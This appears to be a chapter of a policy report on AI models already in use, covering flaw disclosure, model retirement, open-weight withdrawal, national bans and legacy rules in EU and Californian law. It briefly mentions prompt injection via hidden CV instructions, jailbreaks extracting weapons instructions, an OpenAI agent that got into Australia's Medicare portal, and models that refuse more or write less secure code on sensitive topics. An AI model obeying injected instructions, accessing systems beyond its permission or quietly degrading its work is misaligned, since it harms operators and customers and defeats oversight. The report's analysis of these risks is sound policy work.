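Publishing a flaw can help attackers. In ordinary disclosure, a researcher keeps a flaw secret for a limited period, often a few months, while the supplier prepares a fix. Downloaded copies of an old model may never be fixed, in which case publishing the method gives attackers something that will work for as long as people run the model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the reports in one place is also dangerous, because attackers would want to steal them. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, though the organisations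 that receive them presumably store them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a temporary embargo. Researchers could later describe their work in general terms, while the full prompts and harmful outputs stayed confidential. The two authors also argue that secrecy is hard to maintain, because many people who find jailbreaks already post them on social media, and researchers who feel ignored may publish to force a response.

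An embargo still has some use when no fix is coming, because it gives operators time to add controls. But they can use that time only if the warning reaches them as well as developers, and a clearinghouse would have as much trouble as the AI company does in finding the retailer.

How much to publish should depend on who can act on the information. If a model is unusually prone to prompt injection, operators are the victims and can protect themselves. Publicly naming the model and advising operators to remove its ability to make payments gives them most of what they need, and adds little to what attackers already know about prompt injection. But publishing the exact prompt for a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from an open-weight model would not prevent misuse of private copies, which attackers can run outside any operator's controls. Developers and governments still need the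 details to test newer models and judge the danger.

Withholding the prompt means operators have to make up their own tests, as the head of technology did when she invented receipts. A clearinghouse could reduce this work by giving test cases to operators whose identity it had checked, or by running the tests for them.

### Reporting serious incidents and near misses

Operators may also discover a flaw when something goes wrong, and other users of the same model would benefit from knowing about it. On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses". An attack that an employee stopped just before the money left the account might be a near miss, depending on the definition. The plan also aims to reduce AI-related risk in essential services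 and ensure that serious incidents can be reviewed. The government was still working out many of the details the next day, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident. A furniture shop would probably fall outside a law aimed at essential services, so its report might have to be voluntary. Baker also argued that mandatory reporting will have no effect unless organisations monitor what their AI agents are doing. Her example was an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to detect and disclose.

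## Can an old model be withdrawn from use?

Controls around a flawed model limit the damage an attacker can do through it, but sometimes it is safer to stop using the model. A developer that hosts a model can turn it off for everyone on a date it chooses. With an open-weight model, the developer can only stop offering the file, and each operator that already has a copy decides whether to keep running it.

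### How developers retire hosted models

A host can withdraw an old version by restoring an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, by moving users to a newer one, or by retiring the model. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" from the day it announces the retirement until the shutdown date, and customers can still use the model during that period. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a model will fail after its retirement date.

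The table compares the notice these two companies promise with the terms in Google Cloud's *Model versions* and those of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models.

| Company | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Notice may be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
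| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Cloud platforms may set different dates |
| Google Cloud | Announces the date once the next stable version is out | Blocks new access one month before retirement |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's dates for commercial models |

Developers can change these terms. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and said each model would stay available until a set date at least a year after launch. Operators that use a model through another company may also get less notice than the developer gives. On 7 May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) told users of its Copilot programming assistant that they would lose the model on 1 June, although OpenAI is keeping it in its API until January 2027.

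Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that users who value a particular model have to switch to another, and that researchers lose a model they may need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again one day. A retired model can therefore still exist as a file that its developer has to protect from theft.

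Retiring a model for commercial reasons can still improve security, because it gives operators a deadline, which the furniture retailer never had. Every year or two, a business that builds on a hosted model has to revisit its system, choose a new model and test it, although the new model may be no harder to attack.

### Withdrawing a model in an emergency

A six-month notice period is no use if a developer discovers that a model is dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, proposes an early plan for such cases. Its responses range from restricting particular users or limiting how often people can use the model, to removing features, to shutting the model down. The paper advises developers to keep control over access, set up a team that plans for incidents, and agree with business customers in advance that these measures are allowed. It excludes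 downloadable models because developers mostly cannot enforce such restrictions on them.

Published retirement policies contain notice periods and usually a recommended replacement. OpenAI's allows a faster timetable where safety or compliance requires one, but sets no minimum notice for those cases, so a customer cannot tell how much warning it would get. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone within days of its release. An operator whose business would stop without its model should therefore have a second model tested and ready, or a way for staff to do the work by hand.

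### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI's first attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT lasted less than a week. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began withdrawing GPT-4o and seven other models from consumer accounts. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. ChatGPT reopened existing conversations in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

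Many users were upset. One wrote that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect how they worked. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. Four days later he announced that all paying users had it again, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

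OpenAI (2026) announced the second attempt to retire GPT-4o on 29 January, with 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but said retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. If the percentage covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Some of those customers told Fortune's reporters or posted online that GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's warmth, partly because of its extra safeguards against emotional dependence. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty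 of notice. The campaigners had a good case, since two weeks is the notice OpenAI offers business customers before withdrawing a preview model.

Safety complicated the dispute. Before the first removal, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cited, thought that ChatGPT should be more careful with people seeking life advice, but also that losing the old model without warning could hurt those who already relied on it. A developer withdrawing a model because of a security flaw could face the same conflict, since giving dependent users more time to adjust also leaves them exposed to the flaw for longer.

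Business customers and outside software companies had a different timetable.

| Where people used GPT-4o | When OpenAI gave notice | When access ended or will end |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | No advance notice | From 7 August 2025; restored to paying users by 12 August |
| API, chat-only version | November 2025 | Mid-February 2026 |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
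| API, two versions from 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The first API notice gave customers about three months' warning, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported, and other versions of GPT-4o stayed available. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are copies of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions.

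The October 2026 notice is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. Three months is half the minimum for a generally available model, and OpenAI's list of retirements gives no safety or compliance reason for the difference. GPT-5, on the same list, got the full six months. An October thread on the OpenAI community forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". ChatGPT users have had longer warnings since February, with 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

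### What breaks for operators

Suppose a rival of the furniture retailer built its own assistant on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The assistant will stop answering customers on 14 January 2027 unless the rival has moved it to another model by then. Similarly, Make, a company whose customers link online services into automatic routines, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any routine still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 after that date would fail.

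Switching the model's name in the code takes a minute, but the new model may behave differently. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer complained that the suggested replacements refused more requests, used a narrower vocabulary and formatted answers less predictably. Another participant disputed the post's accuracy. A change in format alone could break the rival's program if it looks for the refund amount on the second line of every answer.

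Fine-tuning makes the move harder. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they came from, so the rival would lose the version it had trained on its own support conversations. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. To fine-tune a successor there, the rival would have to start before that date and use a model that OpenAI still accepts for fine-tuning and isn't about to retire.

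The change can also create security problems. A system prompt that kept GPT-4o from obeying hidden instructions may work less well on its replacement, so the rival should repeat its tests with false receipts. It should also check what its program does when a request fails. A badly written program that uses the model to screen refund claims for fraud might go ahead when it gets an error message, as some applications that Li and colleagues studied did.

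Operators can find some of these problems early. OpenAI recommends running typical requests through both the old and new models and comparing the results before switching. Anthropic lets customers download a record of which models each of their applications uses, which helps them find forgotten programs that still depend on an old one. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so even a retired hosted model may still be answering requests.

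### Why deleting an open-weight model leaves copies in use

A developer who deletes an open-weight model from a download site removes only that site's copy. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some put them back online, so the untested model was still available to anyone who wanted it.

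Derivatives make withdrawal harder still. A compressed or merged model is a new file with a new hash and often a new name, so a search for the original's name or hash would miss many derivatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the download site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly making derivatives.

Even large companies can sell products that run on a derivative model without their customers knowing. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. If Moonshot had announced a serious flaw in its model before then, a Cursor customer would have had no reason to think the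 warning applied to them.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model for commercial or political reasons either. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it even if the developer changes the licence for newer versions or the Chinese government restricts exports.

### How to get copies out of use

Removing a model from a hosting site deters casual users and breaks systems that fetch the model from the site each time they start. It would not affect the furniture retailer's assistant, which loads the weights from the retailer's own server. The site could do more for operators like the retailer by keeping the model's page up and replacing the files with a warning, so that anyone who looks up the model learns why it was removed.

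Cloud companies have more power over the copies they run. If DigitalOcean dropped an open-weight model, customers would lose access to it through DigitalOcean's service after 14 days, but they could download the weights and run them elsewhere. Ansari treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in what platform controls cover.

Customers can also pressure suppliers through purchasing rules. A hospital could refuse to buy software containing a withdrawn model and require its suppliers to disclose which models they use. This works best at the start of a contract or at renewal, so it comes too late for the retailer's assistant.

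Somebody at the retailer eventually has to remove the model. Before deleting the main file, the head of technology should cancel the assistant's access to the order database and the payment system, because a forgotten copy can do much less harm without that access. She can then look for the model in backups and on test machines, and ask the software firm's former staff whether they kept a copy. The UK Code's end-of-life principle requires secure deletion of data and settings, but she should still keep the hash, the inventory and any logs that privacy law allows, in case she later discovers that somebody had exploited the assistant.

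### Australia's order to remove DeepSeek

Governments can order their own agencies to take these steps. The Australian Government's *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services*, issued on 4 February 2025, required agencies to prevent the use or installation of products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to "remove all existing instances" found on government systems and devices.

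Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, wrote that DeepSeek's products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". In the passage quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, she referred to DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the possibility that foreign authorities could demand the data. According to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans*, the order banning DeepSeek from government devices took effect the same day and bound non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the electoral commission and the weather bureau.

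The government's published summary of the order gives no deadline for completing the removal. The Tasmanian Government later issued a matching order to its own agencies, "effective immediately". There is little evidence of compliance. Agencies bound by Australia's protective security framework assess themselves each year and the Australian Government publishes an overall report, but the government does not appear to have published how many copies of DeepSeek's software agencies found or removed.

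It is also unclear how far the order extends beyond DeepSeek's app and website. Foster's concern about data collection clearly applies to those, because they send what people type to the company. It applies much less to a downloaded model that an agency runs on its own server with no outside connection. It is harder still to tell whether the order covers a model that an Australian supplier adapted from DeepSeek's weights and renamed. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* uses a broader definition that includes products DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which might cover such a model, but an agency would still need to know what the supplier had used.

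Australia has since made removal more routine. It issued a similar order about the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab on 21 February 2025, according to Australian Government records. In October 2025 it introduced a standing list of products that agencies must remove, Cyber Daily reported. With the list, officials do not have to design a new procedure for each product, but it does not help them find hidden copies.

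Finding copies is a problem in the United States too. In 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI controlled by foreign adversaries. At the time, nobody knew how much of this AI agencies were using, according to SecurityWeek. The federal government also has rules for ending AI uses that fail its requirements, whatever country the model comes from.

### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

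On 20 November 2026, Republicans Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April and, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), also examined whether companies had affordable American alternatives.

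The report's three examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere's Composer 2. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

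In their foreword, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear that removing AI models will also take years and cost taxpayers billions. Replacing the equipment has not ended the problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reported that another House inquiry had found Chinese firms still had footholds in American networks.

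The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. It can change a model from an office, without sending engineers to every mast as a phone company must. The chairs' argument is stronger for companies that do not know which models they are running because, as the chairs point out, a derivative is much harder to trace than a radio. A company can start replacing a model only once somebody has found it, and finding one inside another supplier's product could indeed take years.

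The security risks also depend on how a company uses a model. The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Doing so does not remove flaws in the weights. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That flaw would matter more in a programming tool than in a program that summarises phone calls.

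According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for establishing a model's origin, and a bill of materials for AI. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process.

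The bill of materials and the provenance standard would help most with existing systems, because an operator has to find a model before it can remove or protect it. They would also help with a flawed American model. The proposed bar is narrower than a general ban, and Airbnb could probably keep its customer-service assistant.

### The case against a ban

Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American ones. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairs concede that no American developer yet offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones, and Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading download site.

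A wider ban would therefore be expensive. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the chairs' own findings on price support the point. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money, which is an argument for making the decision for them.

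Gomes argues that restrictions lead people to hide their use when they have no approved alternative. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey was about public chatbots, and much of his other evidence concerns smuggled computer chips, so this evidence does not show how a company would respond to a ban on a particular open-weight model. DoorDash's lawyers would presumably make sure it complied, but a small firm with an unlabelled model on an old server might break the law unknowingly.

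Banning companies such as Airbnb from using a model would also not stop attackers who already have it. The chairs describe breaches at several South Korean financial institutions in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. The chairs' case for removal is stronger where an operator's own system is at risk, as with the insecure code.

Congress is also considering a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Companies could then decide for themselves whether replacing a working model was worth the cost.

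## How do new laws treat AI already on the market?

American lawmakers have proposed bans on Chinese models, but these are not yet law. The European Union and California already have binding laws that cover AI, and lawmakers there had to decide how to treat products already on sale when the rules took effect. Some of these laws exempt an older product until somebody changes it, while others give it a later deadline or apply only a few of the new duties to it.

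Which EU rules apply to a product usually depends on when a company placed it on the market. For AI, this means the first time the company made the system or model available in the Union in the course of business, whether for money or for free, according to the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company can therefore place a model on the market by posting free weights for Europeans to download.

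### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. The furniture retailer's assistant would not be high-risk even if the retailer had customers in France, because answering questions about sofas is not a listed use.

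The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure against attack. Before selling the system, the developer must show that it meets these requirements through a check called a conformity assessment.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

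Article 111 of the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Lawmakers delayed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months, which also gave companies that much longer to put exempt tools on sale.

Lawmakers wrote in a recital, which explains a law without creating rules of its own, that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. If a company lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can go on selling others without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

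Some parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain practices, apply to older systems too. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned supplying a system that foreseeably produces intimate images of people without their consent, if the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. When users get round the precautions, the developer must respond, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. Lawmakers gave open-source release as an example.

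Existing systems also had to meet a new labelling rule quickly. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that computers can detect. Systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The original proposal gave developers until February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*), but lawmakers shortened the extra time from six months to four.

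### A hiring tool first sold in October 2027

Suppose a software company makes a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. It sells the first copy to an employer in Spain on 15 October 2027, seven weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin. In March 2030, it sells a copy to an employer in Poland, with the design unchanged. Both copies are exempt, even though the duties had been in force for more than two years when the second was sold.

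A rival that launches a nearly identical tool in January 2028 has to meet every requirement. One requirement covers attempts by outsiders to alter how a system behaves, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV, David C's example of prompt injection. The rival must design its tool to resist such attacks and keep records of how it did so. The first company has neither duty under the AI Act in 2030, even towards a customer that has just bought its tool.

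Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has changed the system. If the company also sells its tool to town councils, it must bring their version up to standard by then, although a private employer could keep using the old one.

Now suppose the company redesigns the tool in June 2028, replacing the model and adding a feature that scores applicants' video interviews. This is a significant change, so the company has to meet all the requirements for the new version, including the conformity assessment. If it runs the tool on its own servers, it can move every customer to the compliant version at once. But if customers installed the tool themselves, an employer that keeps the 2027 version has changed nothing, so its copy probably remains exempt.

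### What counts as a significant change

*Recital 177* of the AI Act, the lawmakers' original explanation of the exemption, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

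This definition is awkward to apply to an exempt system because it compares the change with what the developer planned for in the conformity assessment, and an exempt hiring tool may never have had one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes the same problem with general-purpose chat systems that someone starts using for a high-risk task.

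CERRE also describes several changes to a hiring tool that are hard to classify even when there has been an assessment:

- The employer starts using the tool for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- The employer retrains it regularly on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly alter how it treats different groups of people.
- The employer adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the developer provided.
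- The developer replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which makes the tool noticeably more or less accurate.

Replacing the model looks most like a change of design, and adjusting a setting least. Regular retraining is harder to judge because it is routine maintenance but can change every weight in the model. The Act allows for systems that keep learning after sale, provided the developer set out the expected changes in the initial conformity assessment. That condition is again a problem for a tool that never had an assessment.

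An employer that substantially modifies an AI system can become responsible for the modified system as if it were the developer. For example, an employer that trains an old tool to judge staff for promotion might take on the developer's duties without realising it.

Tools built on hosted models may lose the exemption first, because they need a new model whenever the developer retires the old one. Tools that run on downloaded weights, like the furniture retailer's assistant, may keep it longest.

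The trigger may also discourage companies from fixing security weaknesses. Suppose the company trains its exempt tool to ignore instructions hidden in CVs. The training changes the weights and may also change how the tool ranks honest applicants. Even adding a filter might end the exemption, because CERRE includes filters among the changes that can affect a system's risks. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave a known weakness alone, since fixing it could require a full conformity assessment.

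In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as European medical device regulators have done. Listing security repairs among the changes that do not count would remove most of the reason to postpone them.

An AI system can become riskier even if nobody changes it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor the patient afterwards. If the first system's developer recalibrates it on newer data, the monitoring system will receive scores unlike those its own developer tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Because the monitoring system's design hasn't changed, it would keep any exemption that ends only when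 the design changes.

### The loophole objection

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in the law when Soares (2026) interviewed him for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* during negotiations on the amendments. He argued that it encourages companies to put systems on the market early, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely.

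EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, makes the same objection to the final text. Both warnings are predictions, since the cut-off is still a year away, and neither source measures how many companies are bringing launches forward to beat it.

Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. They said the exemption for older systems would give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and let people keep using systems they already had.

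The first reason supports a delay, but not exempting a tool on sale in 2030 from standards that were ready two years earlier. The continuity argument is stronger for the Spanish employer, which has relied on the tool since 2027, than for the Polish one buying it for the first time. Lawmakers also expect older systems used by public authorities to comply by August 2030, so they must have thought compliance was possible given enough time.

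### General-purpose models have until August 2027

The EU AI Act treats older general-purpose models more strictly than older high-risk systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, as the language models behind chatbots do. Developers that placed one on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply with the Act's rules for such models by 2 August 2027, even if they leave the model unchanged.

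The rules require most developers to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork but still need the copyright policy and the summary. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents.

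Some of this is difficult for a model that a company trained years ago. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, acknowledge the difficulty. In them, the European Commission (2025) says that developers of models from before August 2025 need not retrain them or make them unlearn material in three situations:

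- It is not possible to do so for actions the developer took in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is no longer available.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

A developer that relies on this must clearly disclose the problem and justify its position in both its copyright policy and its training-data summary. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison, found the final guidelines clearer than earlier versions about what older models need and what their developers must disclose.

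Suppose the AI company behind the furniture retailer's base model offered it in Europe in the summer of 2023 and has since lost the list of web pages it collected. If the model counts as general-purpose, the company will have to publish a summary by August 2027 and state in it what is missing and why, but it won't have to retrain the model. The retailer's head of technology could then learn that the list is lost, but she still couldn't check whether the model learned from a poisoned furniture forum.

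The concession concerns only missing records and training data, and the developer's explanation goes in documents about copyright and data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must still protect it against attack. Because retraining often fails to remove a flaw, a developer may be better able to meet that duty by adding filters or guarding the weights.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission says it will use them when enforcing the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to reduce the risks of a model or recall the model from the market, though a recall would not affect copies already downloaded.

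### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. This includes products that contain AI models, such as smart home assistants and some security cameras. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely, supply them without known exploitable flaws, and address newly discovered flaws for a support period, usually at least five years. Article 69 exempts products placed on the market before that date unless they are substantially modified.

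But Article 69 makes an exception for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents in all products the Act covers, regardless of when they were sold. The duty can therefore apply to a camera from 2019.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw to take control of its old cameras, for example, must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a full notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national computer security incident response team, which normally shares them with its counterparts in the other countries where the manufacturer sold the cameras. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

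The manufacturer of the 2019 camera has to report the flaw, but this Act does not require a fix. If the manufacturer never produces one, the 14-day period for the final report never begins. Reporting still helps operators, because manufacturers should also tell users about severe incidents and how to protect themselves. Manufacturers can do this on a website, or directly if they know who the users are.

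Manufacturers need not report a flaw that a researcher found in good faith and nobody has used in an attack. ComplexDiscovery, a news site, noted in September that the Act's provisions on fines do not appear to take effect until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers may therefore face no fine under the Act for failing to report during the first 15 months of the duty.

The Act's exemption is also narrower than the AI Act's. The requirements apply to each individual product, so one early sale doesn't allow a manufacturer to keep supplying an insecure design. If a manufacturer introduces a camera in 2026 and is still making the same model in 2028, the cameras it supplied in 2026 are exempt from the design rules, but those it first supplies in 2028 must comply.

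Under this law, an update designed to reduce a security risk does not count as a substantial modification if the product's intended purpose stays the same. An update that adds features may count, because new features usually give attackers more ways in. The camera's manufacturer can therefore patch an old model without losing its exemption, but the developer of an old hiring tool has no such assurance.

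### The new Product Liability Directive

Under EU product liability law, people can claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury or damage caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the rules from 1985.

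The new Directive expressly counts software and AI systems as products. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the old one covered standalone software. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product was defective. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can be liable for failing to provide one needed for safety.

Suppose a manufacturer supplies two identical smart heating controllers, one in November 2026 and one in January 2027, and never patches a flaw in them. An attacker later uses the flaw to overheat a homeowner's boiler, which starts a fire. If the homeowner has the November controller, the manufacturer can argue that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect when it went on sale. If the homeowner has the January controller, they can also base a claim on the missing update.

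A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new Directive, because the modified product counts as a new one. According to the Directive's recitals, the modification can come from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. A system might therefore stay within the AI Act's limits on learning and still become a new product for compensation purposes.

None of this would help the furniture retailer recover fraudulent refunds, because the Directive compensates individuals and does not cover a company's financial losses.

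### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The retailer's 2023 model is almost certainly far below this threshold.

Some of the law's duties begin with a release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model released in 2025 doesn't need a report unless its developer releases a substantially modified version.

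The duty to report critical safety incidents applies regardless of when the model was released. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident involving any of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If a developer released one frontier model in June 2025 and another in June 2026, only the second would need a transparency report at release, but the developer would have to report a critical incident involving either.

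The definition of a critical incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. An attack on an older model that merely cost a business money would rarely qualify, so the law is unlikely to produce much information about prompt injection.

### The cut-off rules compared

In the table, "existing products" means those on the market before the cut-off for each law.

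| Law | Cut-off | Duties that reach existing products | What ends the exemption or extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | The Act's bans; full compliance by 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities | A significant change in design |
| AI Act, marking of generated content | 2 August 2026 | Marking output so that computers can detect it | The deadline of 2 December 2026 |
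| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | All the rules for such models, though the Commission does not require retraining in some cases | The deadline of 2 August 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027, for each individual product | Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | A substantial modification, which does not include most security updates |
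| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | None of the new rules; those from 1985 still apply | A substantial modification, including through an update or continuous learning |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Reporting critical safety incidents involving any frontier model | Release of a substantially modified version, which needs a transparency report |

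## What happened when the US government applied its rules to AI it already used?

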